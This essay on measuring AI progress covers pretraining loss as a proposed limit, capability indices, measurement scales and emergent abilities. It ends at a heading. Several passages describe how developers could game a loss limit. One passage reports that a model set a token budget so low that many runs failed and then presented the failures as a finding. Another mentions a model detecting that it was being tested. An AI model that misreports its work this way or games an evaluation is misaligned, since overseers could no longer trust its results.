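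Companies would still have to agree on which text to predict. OpenAI uses text from its own codebase, because its staff rely most on prediction error there to judge pretraining. Pachocki admits that predicting code is a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given their training data. Familiarity with the code could also distort comparisons between newer models. If OpenAI's models were trained on a lot of the company's other code, they have an advantage on this test, and 0.819 understates how good Microsoft's model is relative to them.

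Larsen, Lifland and Westover think a third party could fairly easily make a shared set of text for all the leading companies (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, 2026). That would remove any advantage a company gets from testing on its own text, but somebody would have to decide how much of the shared text should be code, poetry or Portuguese. Legg and Hutter's measure has the same difficulty, because somebody has to decide how to weight its environments.

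### Equal losses, unequal scores

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in December by publishing the losses of his own company's models. He calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for example in forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he thinks it is an inadequate basis for a limit. His first objection is that loss doesn't capture reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from rewards for doing them well.

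Kaplan compared losses with scores on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, to show how much this stage can add. These figures come from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of his article.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | | |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
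| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| **Anthropic** | | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Claude's losses are lower than OpenAI's, but that alone doesn't make them better. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve — and Says OpenAI's Speed Limit Won't Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's warning that each company uses its own data and units. The AECI scores aren't perfectly comparable between companies either, because Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal setup and OpenAI's models in their public one.

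GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher. If companies had agreed to keep loss from going below 0.89, the limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher than GPT-4.5. The score also doesn't rise at a steady rate as loss falls. From GPT-4o to o3, the loss fell by 0.002 and the score rose by 22 points. From o3 to GPT-6.2, the loss fell by about seventy times as much, and the score rose by 27 points.

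One comparison in the table supports Pachocki's view. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 both answer without reasoning at length first, so they are more alike than GPT-4o and o1. GPT-4.5's loss is 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's, and it scores 10 points higher. Better training after pretraining may explain some of that gain, but the gain is what one would expect if a better base model makes a better finished model when the rest of the process is similar.

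Pachocki could also say that reinforcement learning only draws out abilities a model gained in pretraining. He describes later training as eliciting a model's "latent capabilities", and reasoning is a good example, since GPT-4 could already reason usefully in steps before there were dedicated reasoning models. But nobody can tell from a model's loss how many latent abilities it has, or how much work it will take to bring them out.

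Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, have similar losses, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress between them came from later training and the move to reasoning models. Someone tracking only the loss would have thought that progress had almost stopped, even though METR's time horizons grew from minutes to hours over part of that period.

According to Faisal, Kaplan says that loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper one. That seems roughly right, although poor later training can also make a model worse. Loss works well for comparing successive base models from one company on the same text. It is a much weaker guide to finished models, whose abilities also depend on later training.

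### Making a model look worse

Companies normally want a low loss, but if they had agreed to a limit, they would have a reason to make their losses look high. Kaplan thinks they could do so easily. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once people use it as a target.

机器之心 lists several of Kaplan's examples. A developer could change how quickly the model's adjustments shrink towards the end of pretraining, or add a second training objective alongside prediction. They could replace next-token prediction with a method such as text diffusion, which refines a whole passage at once, or leave the test text in a format the model isn't used to. Any of these could raise the loss without weakening the model that comes out of reinforcement learning.

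It would also cost the company almost nothing, because customers don't pay for a low pretraining loss. To get a low score on an index like the ECI, a company would have to make its product worse or lie about the results, and auditors would be more likely to catch the lie.

Larsen and colleagues give a cruder example. A company could surely build an extremely capable model that never wrote the letter Z. The model would give any token containing a Z a probability of zero, and the logarithm of one divided by zero is infinite, so a single Z in the test text would make its loss infinite. If the model instead gave each of those tokens a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰, and one token in a thousand contained a Z, its loss would rise by about 0.23, which is enough to cancel the whole improvement from GPT-3.5 to the model that solved the mathematical problems.

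An auditor who read the training code would probably notice a missing letter. Other cases are less clear, because a company might have honest reasons to predict several tokens at a time, fill in gaps in the middle of a text, or change its tokenizer. Larsen and colleagues still think a limit on loss would be better than nothing, and that people could amend the rules as problems appeared.

The risk of gaming is a stronger objection to using prediction error to set limits than to using it to measure intelligence. When researchers gain nothing from a high loss, they have every reason to get it as low as they can. Pachocki notes that many teams have worked hard to lower it over the years, and that general intelligence has kept improving as they did. Past losses may therefore be more trustworthy than those companies would report under an agreement on limits.

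Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning. They could start with a smaller, cheaper base model and train it much more afterwards. They could even move ordinary next-token prediction into that later stage, which a test taken right after pretraining would not cover. The loss would then stay within the limit but become a worse guide to what the finished models could do.

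He also thinks that this route could be less safe, because heavy reinforcement learning magnifies developers' mistakes in setting the rewards. Among four Claude models that went through later training at about the same time, those with larger base models did better on automated tests of misaligned behaviour. Scores, where lower is better, fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls this preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was the most likely of the four to detect that it was being tested.

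### The bend in the curve

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to published figures for OpenAI's losses. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast. According to 机器之心, METR also found that the ECI had not sped up as much, so measuring intelligence by loss shows a much sharper acceleration than measuring it by the ECI.

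Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord suspects the shape of the graph is an artifact of how OpenAI measured the losses. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it possible, and notes that OpenAI admits to having only a small amount of unseen text. The small sample may matter less than it seems to, because every model is tested on the same text, and an unusually easy file would tend to lower all their losses together.

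A change of tokenizer could have distorted the graph more. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used the cl100k tokenizer, and GPT-4o moved to o200k, which has about twice as many different tokens. Some people worry that the graph doesn't correct for this. If the new tokens were 5% longer on average, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would be equivalent to 0.861 on the old tokens, and the improvement since GPT-4 would be 0.049 instead of 0.006. An uncorrected switch would make the slow years look too slow and the later fall too sudden. But GPT-4o came out in 2024, so the switch can't have caused a bend in 2026 by itself.

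Anthropic's curve, based on different text, also became steeper this year. Its loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.250 for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, or about 0.020 a year. From then until November's unreleased model, it fell by 0.043 a year. This makes it less likely that OpenAI's bend is purely an artifact. But Anthropic's rate only doubled, while OpenAI's rose sevenfold, so much of the bend may be particular to OpenAI.

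gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers an explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If researchers make discoveries at a steady rate but can't use them until the third year, the loss stays flat and then plunges. Pachocki's own account is compatible with this. He attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and only in smaller part to AI automating the work, though he says AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the newest models.

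The unknown floor makes any such curve harder to interpret. A model that predicts fair coin tosses cannot get its loss below 0.693, however intelligent it is, because each result is unpredictable. Code is also partly unpredictable, for instance in the names programmers give variables. *Leon Lang's Shortform* explains that the loss is the sum of the entropy of the data, which no model can reduce, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones and can fall to zero.

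Nobody knows how OpenAI's losses divide between the two. The table shows how much avoidable error would remain, compared with GPT-3.5, at three invented values of the floor.

| Loss | Floor at 0 | Floor at 0.3 | Floor at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 92% | 88% | 79% |
| 0.76 (the model that solved open problems) | 77% | 67% | 41% |
| 0.69 (within the range Pachocki expects next) | 70% | 57% | 23% |

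With a floor of 0.6, the fall from 0.99 to 0.91 removes a fifth of the avoidable error, while the slightly smaller fall from 0.76 to 0.69 removes 44% of the avoidable error that remains. With a floor of zero, the two falls remove 8% and 9%. Pachocki expects progress on the graph to slow near the floor, with ever smaller gains corresponding to larger leaps in intelligence. This is plausible, because a model tends to learn common, easy patterns first, and the remaining ones may take understanding to predict. But some of the remaining patterns could be obscure trivia, and learning those would be a much smaller advance in intelligence. A flattening loss curve can mean either that a company has stopped improving its models or that its models have almost nothing left to learn from that text.

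## What kind of quantity a capability score is

Equal drops in a model's loss aren't necessarily equal improvements, and the same is true of equal gains in test scores. If a model's score rises from 40% to 50% one year and to 60% the next, it gains ten points each year, but whether the model improves by the same amount each year depends on what kind of quantity the score is. It also isn't obvious that ability is a single quantity.

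### One ability or many

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in others, even ones as different as French and music. He attributed this to a general factor, g, that all the subjects drew on to some extent. Psychologists have since found the same pattern in almost every large set of mental tests, and g typically accounts for 40 to 50% of the variation in people's scores.

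In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) applies Spearman's idea to machines by treating 39 language models as the pupils and 14 benchmarks as the tests. He points out that "general intelligence" in psychology describes correlations between abilities, not the number of abilities. A group of chess computers would have a strong general factor if the best at openings were also the best at endgames, even though they could do nothing but play chess.

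Language models' scores on different benchmarks are correlated. Epoch AI compared how pairs of benchmarks rank the same models, using a measure that is 1 when the order is identical and 0 when there is no relation. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. According to Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, a model's position on the ECI also predicts its scores on individual benchmarks very well.

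Some of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones, since models released years apart differ on almost any task, as Epoch AI itself cautions. Similarly, shoe size correlates with arithmetic skill in a school with pupils aged 5 to 15, because older children have bigger feet and have had more lessons. That correlation doesn't show that the two are one ability. A fairer test would compare models released within a few months of each other.

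Models with similar capability scores often have different strengths. Jaeho Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives GPT-6 Astra 166 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and Claude Fable 5.1 164. On a version of the index that covers only software engineering, Fable leads 167 to 164. Ho and colleagues had earlier found that Claude models beat their predicted scores on a programming benchmark and fell short on one that involves images. After general capability is accounted for, the largest remaining pattern is a combination of strong coding with weak vision and mathematics, which Epoch AI calls "Claudiness".

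In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue that intelligence isn't a single quantity. Like Legg and Hutter, they define it by success at a broad range of goals in a broad range of environments. But they think any list of goals and environments, and any way of weighting them, will be arbitrary. One model of general intelligence might give a system a score of 3.56, while another that is about as plausible would give it a very different score.

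Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI "strange" because it combines abilities far above ours with mistakes that few people would make, such as confusing a strawberry with a toy poodle. They compare these mistakes to optical illusions, which fool people without anyone taking this as proof that we lack general intelligence. If intelligence were a single scale, a system that made even one such mistake would rank low on it. They argue that if intelligences can't be ranked from lowest to highest, then whatever is growing exponentially on graphs of progress isn't intelligence.

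A recent episode supports their point about weights. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, revised its index twice in a week, adding new tests and dropping one that models had mastered. Neither Fable 5.1 nor GPT-6 Astra changed in that time, but according to the Turkish news report *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı* (TRT Haber), Fable led by 66 to 61 under the original version, by 57 to 55 four days later, and then tied with Astra at 53.

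Other results are less sensitive to the choice of tests. Ho and colleagues recalculated the yearly rise in ability 100 times, each time dropping some of their benchmarks at random. Their main estimate was 0.55 units a year, and 95% of the recalculated figures fell between 0.43 and 0.64. However, the benchmarks all came from one collection, which Ho and colleagues think probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning.

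Weights also matter less when one system is better at everything. If a new model beats an old one on every task, any sensible set of weights will rank it higher. The weights can still change the shape of the growth. Here is the invented hourly output of a machine that does two kinds of work:

| Year | Problems solved | Drawings finished | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 20 | 12 | 16 |
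| 3 | 40 | 14 | 27 |
| 4 | 80 | 16 | 48 |

The machine improved every year, however problems and drawings are weighted. Its score grew exponentially if only problems count and linearly if only drawings count. The average of the two grew by 60%, then 69%, then 78%, which is faster than exponential.

*Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that intelligence is not a single quantity. It says the same is true of animal intelligence, yet people far outdo chimpanzees, so machines could one day outdo people in the same way. That seems right, because if one side is better at nearly everything that matters, we can tell it is ahead without deciding exactly how much each ability counts. But the argument is about how large a gap can become, and it doesn't help measure how fast the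 gap is opening.

### Equal index scores, unequal work

Two models can also tie on an index and perform very differently on real work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and staff graded the results by hand against the standard they expect of employees. No model fully met that standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, though the two roughly tie at the top of the ECI.

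This is one employer with a small set of tasks, and a different employer might prefer the other model. Still, a 17-point gap is large for two models rated equal on the index. It may be partly because benchmarks favour work that is easy to mark. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an October round in which the leaders, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%. Models did better at clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis than at tasks that required judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token budget so low that 22% of runs could not return an answer, then reported the failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

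A score of 65% means that the work satisfied 65% of the items on the graders' checklist. Hong and colleagues warn that the models may have satisfied the easier items, so the score doesn't necessarily mean that they are 65% of the way to automating the job. Satisfying the remaining items could take longer than it took to reach 65%.

An extra point is also worth more at some scores than at others. While a model's work still contains mistakes, somebody has to check all of it, so going from 80% to 90% may save little time. At 100%, the employer can hand over the task. A chart-making task had already reached this point, and Hong and colleagues removed it from the study because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Removing mastered tasks lowers the average. If five equally weighted tasks average 65%, adding back a sixth at 100% would raise the average to 71%.

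### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

The psychologist S. S. Stevens gave the standard account of such problems in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), which classifies scales by how freely one can change the numbers without losing information.

On an ordinal scale, only the order means anything. Geologists rate minerals from 1 to 10 according to which scratch which, with corundum at 9 and diamond at 10. Diamond is about four times as hard as corundum, but the scale shows only that it is harder, so it would work just as well if geologists relabelled diamond as 50.

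Differences also have meaning on an interval scale. The step from 10°C to 20°C is as large as the step from 20°C to 30°C, and the two are still equal in Fahrenheit, where the temperatures are 50, 68 and 86. But 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C, because 0°C is just the point where water freezes.

On a ratio scale, zero means there is none of the quantity. Twenty kilograms is twice as much as ten, and the ratio is the same if both are converted to pounds.

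| Scale | What one may change | Growth claims that make sense |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Any labels, if the order stays the same | It rose; A overtook B |
| Interval | The zero and the size of the unit | It rose steadily; it sped up; this year's gain was twice last year's |
| Ratio | Only the size of the unit | It grew by 40%; it doubled; its percentage growth rate is rising |

Percentage growth on an interval scale depends on where the zero is placed, and that choice is arbitrary. Suppose an index stands at 130, 131, 133 and 137 in successive years. The yearly gain doubles each time, wherever the zero is. The percentage growth rises from 0.8% to 1.5% to 3%, which looks hyperexponential. If the publisher subtracts 129 from every score, the numbers become 1, 2, 4 and 8, and the growth is exponential. Subtracting 129.5 instead gives 0.5, 1.5, 3.5 and 7.5, and the percentage growth falls from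 200% to 133% to 114%. We therefore need a zero that isn't arbitrary to tell exponential growth from hyperexponential growth.

One of Stevens's critics, the statistician Frederic Lord, published a story in 1953 about a professor who averages the numbers on footballers' shirts, which are only labels, and learns something useful from the result. Lord was right that arithmetic works on any numbers, but the scale matters when somebody uses the result to conclude something about hardness, heat or ability.

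A number's scale depends on what we take it to measure. A test score is on a ratio scale as a count of correct answers, but it may be only ordinal as a measure of ability. Even the order is sometimes doubtful. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 4,000 models from a public leaderboard in *AI Cartography* and warn that combined scores are very noisy, which makes it hard to tell when a higher rank reflects a better model.

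### Straightening any curve

If a scale is only ordinal, the shape of a rising curve on it has no meaning. Suppose a model's scores in four successive years are 20, 50, 60 and 61, so that progress seems to have stalled. The same scores could be relabeled 1, 2, 3 and 4, which would make progress look steady, or 1, 2, 4 and 8, which would make it look exponential. Each set of labels keeps the scores in the same order, which is all the information an ordinal scale contains.

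To prove this in general, let f(t) be the score at time t, and suppose that it rises continuously and never pauses. Each score x on the curve then occurs at exactly one time, T(x). Higher scores occur later, so replacing every x with T(x) preserves their order. At time t, the score f(t) becomes T(f(t)), which equals t, so the new graph is a straight line.

The label 2^T(x) makes the curve exponential, since it equals 2^t at time t and so doubles every year. Using 1/(s − T(x)) instead, where s is any date after the end of the record, gives a hyperbolic curve that goes to infinity at time s, even though the machine has not changed.

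People who write tests do something similar to relabeling an axis, though less openly, when they choose the questions. If most of the questions are slightly too hard for today's best model, next year's score will rise sharply, but if most are far too hard, it will rise slowly.

Relabelling the levels on the vertical axis doesn't change the dates on which they are reached. If one company reaches every level eight months after another, the gap is eight months under any labels. All the curves on a graph must share the same labels, so labels that straighten one company's curve will usually bend another's.

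### A falling error rate

The choice of scale can matter even when everyone agrees on the facts. Suppose a model does jobs with many steps. Each step carries the same independent risk of a mistake, and one mistake ruins the job. The error rate per step halves every year for five years.

| Year | Error per step | Success on one step | Log-odds of success on one step | Success on 100 steps | Steps at 50% success |
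|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 90% | 2.20 | 0.003% | 7 |
| 2 | 5% | 95% | 2.94 | 0.6% | 14 |
| 3 | 2.5% | 97.5% | 3.66 | 8% | 27 |
| 4 | 1.25% | 98.75% | 4.37 | 28% | 55 |
| 5 | 0.625% | 99.375% | 5.07 | 53% | 111 |

Success on a single step levels off just below 100%. The gains shrink from 5 points to 2.5 and then 1.25, so someone who saw only this column might think the technology had nearly finished improving.

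The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. They are 9 to 1 at a 90% chance of success and 159 to 1 at 99.375%. The log-odds, which are the natural logarithm of the odds, rise by between 0.70 and 0.75 each year, so their graph over time is close to a straight line.

The last column gives the length, in steps, of a job that the model completes half the time. With a 10% error rate, the chance of completing n steps is 0.9ⁿ, which drops to a half after 6.6 steps. For an error rate e, the exact length is ln 0.5 ÷ ln(1 − e). When e is small this is roughly 0.69 ÷ e, so halving the error rate almost exactly doubles the length of the job, and the column grows exponentially.

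In this simple model, raising the required success rate shortens the jobs without changing their growth rate. At 80% reliability the jobs are about 2, 4, 9, 18 and 36 steps long, about a third as long as at 50%.

Real workers also notice some of their mistakes. Suppose the model makes errors at the rates in the table, but learns to catch and fix 20% of them in year 2, 40% in year 3, 60% in year 4 and 80% in year 5. The rate of uncorrected errors is then 10%, 4%, 1.5%, 0.5% and 0.125%, and the job lengths are 7, 17, 46, 138 and 554 steps. The yearly growth factor rises from 2.6 to 4, so growth is hyperexponential. If the model caught and fixed every error in year 6, it could complete jobs of any length, even though it would still make mistakes. Its success rate on a single step, counting the fixes, would have risen only from 99.875% to 100%.

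### Emergent abilities and the choice of metric

The column for 100-step jobs looks like a sudden breakthrough. The model almost never succeeds in the first two years, but by the fifth it succeeds more than half the time. Researchers have argued about similar jumps in real models since 2022, when Jason Wei and colleagues published *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, which called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it. GPT-3 models, for example, scored close to zero on arithmetic until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP, and then improved sharply. Such jumps worried people because a laboratory might train a slightly larger model and get an ability nobody had expected.

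Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jumps often came from the scoring. They gave multiplication and addition problems to models from the GPT-3 family. When only a completely correct answer counted, the larger models seemed to acquire the ability abruptly. When they scored the same answers by how many digits would have to change to correct them, performance improved smoothly with size.

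Schaeffer and colleagues also examined claims of emergence on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests. More than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two metrics. One gives credit only if the answer matches the correct text exactly. The other, used for multiple-choice questions, gives full marks if the option the model rates most likely is correct, and nothing otherwise. To show that they understood the cause, they deliberately produced apparent emergence in image-processing networks by scoring them with all-or-nothing metrics.

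Small tests add to the effect. In the first year of the example, the model completes a 100-step job once in about 38,000 attempts. A test with 200 questions would almost certainly record zero, so an ability that was improving all along would seem absent.

Wei answered in a blog post that the strict metric is often the one people care about. Someone who asks for a sum wants the right total, and it isn't clear how much credit a nearly right one deserves. He is right about usefulness, and his point is compatible with what Schaeffer and colleagues found. For a customer who needs 100-step jobs done, the product does go from useless to useful, but an engineer who had watched the error rate per step could have predicted roughly when this would happen.

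Du, Zeng and colleagues gave a different reply in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), where they plotted test performance against pretraining loss instead of model size. On several tests, models did no better than chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve. The researchers measured loss on their own data, so this figure isn't comparable with OpenAI's losses. On multiple-choice exams, the threshold remained when they switched to smooth metrics. So all-or-nothing scoring explains many of the jumps, but perhaps not all.

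Smooth metrics have also proved less useful for forecasting than hoped. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2025), Schaeffer and other colleagues traced part of the difficulty to the probabilities that models assign to wrong answers. Suppose a model's probability for the right option on a multiple-choice question rises from 0.2 to 0.3, but its probability for one of the wrong options rises from 0.25 to 0.4. The model has improved by the smooth metric but still gets the question wrong. Predicting its score therefore requires predicting the probability of each wrong option as well as the right one.

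### Ability minus difficulty

Psychologists who design exams have a method for turning marks into something closer to an interval scale. Item response theory assumes that the chance of answering a question correctly depends on the difference between the person's ability and the question's difficulty. The ECI uses a similar model, with whole benchmarks in place of single questions. In Ho and colleagues' version, the expected score is:

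1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the slope, or how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. With α set to 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. A model one unit above the difficulty scores 73%, two units 88% and three units 95%. A computer adjusts C, D and α until the predicted scores fit the real ones as closely as possible.

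Ability and difficulty enter the formula only as the difference C − D, so adding 10 to every ability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, as does doubling them all and halving the slopes. The zero and the unit can therefore be chosen freely, as on an interval scale. Ho and colleagues set them by giving WinoGrande, an easy benchmark of everyday sentence puzzles, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

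On a scale that sets the difficulty of the WinoGrande benchmark at 0, GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60, o1-mini 2.16 and GPT-5 2.65. It is reasonable to say that o1-mini is about halfway from GPT-4 to GPT-5, because moving the zero doesn't affect this. But it isn't reasonable to say that GPT-5 is 66% more capable than GPT-4, because that percentage depends on where the zero is. If WinoGrande's difficulty had been set at 10, the same calculation would have given 9%.

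The equal units depend on the curve in the formula, which is an assumption. In the falling-error example, suppose the test consists of single steps. If expected scores follow the S-shaped curve above, ability is proportional to the log-odds and rises almost steadily. If the score instead rises in a straight line with ability until it reaches 100%, growth in ability slows nearly to a stop, as growth in the score does.

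Ho and colleagues tried both curves on their data and found that they fit about equally well, with the S-curve explaining 86.4% of the variation in scores and the clipped straight line 86.8%. The choice of curve matters less here than in the example because they combine many benchmarks. When models score near the top of an easy benchmark, there is usually a harder one on which they score in the middle, where the two curves are similar. The problem remains at the edges of the data. Most models score near zero on the hardest benchmarks, where the S-curve is almost flat, and Ho and colleagues think they have probably overestimated how hard those benchmarks are.

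With suitable data, one can compare gaps in ability without knowing the curve that relates ability to score. Suppose that model A scores 50% on an easy test and model B scores 50% on a hard one. If scores depend only on ability minus difficulty, B's ability exceeds A's by the difference in difficulty between the tests. If B also scores 70% on the easy test and a third model, C, scores 70% on the hard one, C's ability exceeds B's by that same difference, so the two gaps in ability are equal. In 1964 the mathematical psychologist Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey worked out the conditions under which this kind of reasoning yields a full interval scale.

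The method requires that scores on both tests change with ability in the same way. Ho and colleagues found that benchmarks differ in this respect, so their formula gives each one its own slope. They also use one average score per benchmark, so splitting a benchmark into two would double its influence on every model's capability score.

Even a perfect interval scale of this kind wouldn't settle whether ability grows linearly or exponentially. The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch developed one of the first item response models, and in 1960 he wrote the model as a ratio, with the odds of success equal to ability divided by difficulty. Taking logarithms turns this division into a subtraction. The two versions make identical predictions, so no test result could favour either. In the falling-error example, with difficulty fixed at 1 in the dividing version, ability rises almost linearly in the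 subtracting version (2.20, 2.94, 3.66, 4.37, 5.07) and almost exponentially in the dividing version (9, 19, 39, 79, 159).

### Chess ratings and IQ

The physicist Arpad Elo designed the rating system that most chess organisations now use, and websites that ask people to vote between chatbots' answers have adopted similar ones. In the usual modern version, a player's expected score, counting a draw as half a win, is:

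1 ÷ (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating) ÷ 400))

In the Elo system, a player rated 100 points above an opponent has an expected score of 64%. A 200-point lead gives 76%, and a 400-point lead gives 91%. This is the item response model with an opponent in place of a question. As in that model, adding 1,000 points to everybody's rating wouldn't change any expected score, so a player rated 2,400 isn't twice as good as one rated 1,200.

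Elo ratings give testable predictions, which is a point in their favour. If Anna leads Boris by 200 points and Boris leads Clara by 200, Anna should score 91% against Clara. If the players' styles beat each other in a cycle, as in rock, paper, scissors, this prediction would fail and no single scale would fit the results.

The size of a rating point also depends on an assumed curve. Elo originally used the bell curve, and many organisations later changed to the formula above. Both give the stronger player an expected score of 76% for a lead of 200 points. For a lead of 800, the bell curve gives the weaker player 0.2%, while the formula gives 1%, more than four times as much. Large rating gaps are therefore less certain than small ones, unless players in between link the two ends.

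IQ scores rank people on a scale whose equal spacing is assumed rather than tested. The publisher of a test ranks a large sample of people by their raw marks, then assigns scores to fit a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. Someone who beats 84% of people gets 115, and someone who beats 97.7% gets 130. Replacing the raw marks with their squares or logarithms wouldn't change anybody's IQ, because the publisher uses only the ranking. The step from 85 to 100 equals the step from 115 to 130 only because the publisher spaced the scores that way.

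IQ is a poor scale for machines that may go beyond the human range. Only about one person in 76 billion would have an IQ of 200, and fewer people than that are alive, so no sample could show which raw score corresponds to it. Chilson and Schwitzgebel add that performance on IQ puzzles at best correlates with broader abilities in humans. A language model that does well on them may lack the abilities that usually accompany a high score in people.

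### What could justify percentages

A natural zero isn't enough to turn a score into a ratio scale. We could give an Elo rating of 0 to a program that moves at random, much as Legg and Veness gave random agents a score of zero. A player rated 2,000 would then have twice the rating of one rated 1,000, but nothing about the stronger player's chess would be double, because a gap of 1,000 points has the same effect on results anywhere on the scale.

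Weight and length have ratio scales because their amounts add up, but most abilities don't combine this way. For example, twenty thousand thermostats together couldn't match the ability of one mathematician.

The history of temperature suggests another way to get a ratio scale. Early mercury and alcohol thermometers could agree at two fixed points and still disagree in between, so which degrees counted as equal depended on the liquid. In the mid-nineteenth century William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, defined temperature by the heat that an ideal engine takes in and gives out. His definition didn't depend on any liquid, and it had a true zero. A capability score could get a ratio scale in the same way if doubling it always had the same effect on a quantity that everyone already measures on a ratio scale, whichever set of tests produced the score.

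Ho and colleagues took a small step in this direction by comparing their ability scores with METR's time horizons. One unit of ability corresponds to tasks about 40 times as long, and the fit is fairly good, with 85% of the variation explained. Time is on a ratio scale, so "the horizon doubled" has a definite meaning: the tasks are twice as long. It doesn't follow that the model is twice as able, or that going from one hour to two is as big an achievement as going from one month to two. The relationship also comes from a few dozen models at most, tested largely on software, whereas a law of physics holds for every engine.

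For some purposes the speed of progress matters more than the amount of ability, and speed can have a ratio scale even when ability doesn't. Suppose a laboratory would need twelve months to get from one model's level to the next without AI assistance, and needs six with it. Assistance doubles the laboratory's speed over that stretch, however the two levels are labeled, because the comparison depends only on how long the work takes. But the laboratory does the work only once, so someone has to estimate how long it would have taken without assistance.

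## How capability rises with computing power

Many people in AI think that capability grows with the logarithm of computing power, and Sam Altman's remark about intelligence and resources is one version of this claim. As a formula, capability = a + b × log₁₀(compute), so every tenfold increase in compute adds b to capability. If compute grows fivefold a year, as it has for leading language models, its logarithm rises by about 0.7 a year and capability rises by about 0.7b. Exponential growth in compute would therefore produce only linear growth in capability.

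### Felten's chess graph

In January 2018 the computer scientist Ed Felten argued for this pattern on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. His evidence was a graph of chess programs' Elo ratings, which had risen in an almost straight line for more than 30 years. Over the same period computing power had grown by about 60% a year, and the algorithms had also improved exponentially.

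Chess programs need so much computing power because they look ahead, and each extra move multiplies the number of positions to check. If each player always has ten possible moves, looking four moves ahead means checking 10,000 positions, and looking six moves ahead means checking a million. Ten times the computing power therefore lets the program look one move further, whether it previously looked four moves ahead or fourteen. Good programs ignore unpromising moves, which makes the multiplier smaller but doesn't remove it.

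This explains why foresight grows with the logarithm of computing power. It doesn't explain why each extra move of foresight adds a similar number of rating points, a pattern people found by having programs play each other and human opponents.

Looking further ahead could be harder in real-world planning than in chess. A chess player has roughly the same number of choices at each move however far ahead she looks, but someone forecasting house prices has more to consider over ten years than over one, such as new railway lines and changes of government. Looking four steps ahead gives 16 combinations if there are two possibilities at each step, and 81 if there are three. However, a planner who remembers a good strategy doesn't have to repeat the search that found it.

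Felten used chess to question whether self-improving machines would cause an intelligence explosion. If designing better machines is like chess, a more intelligent designer improves its successors only slightly faster. He supposes that intelligence grows at a rate proportional to its own logarithm, so its level at time T would be roughly proportional to T log T. From T = 100 to T = 200, intelligence would then grow by a factor of about 2.3, compared with 2 if it grew linearly from zero. Felten finds such diminishing returns very plausible, but says we can't know for sure. Chess alone is weak evidence about engineering, where a new idea can make a long search unnecessary.

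### Five fields

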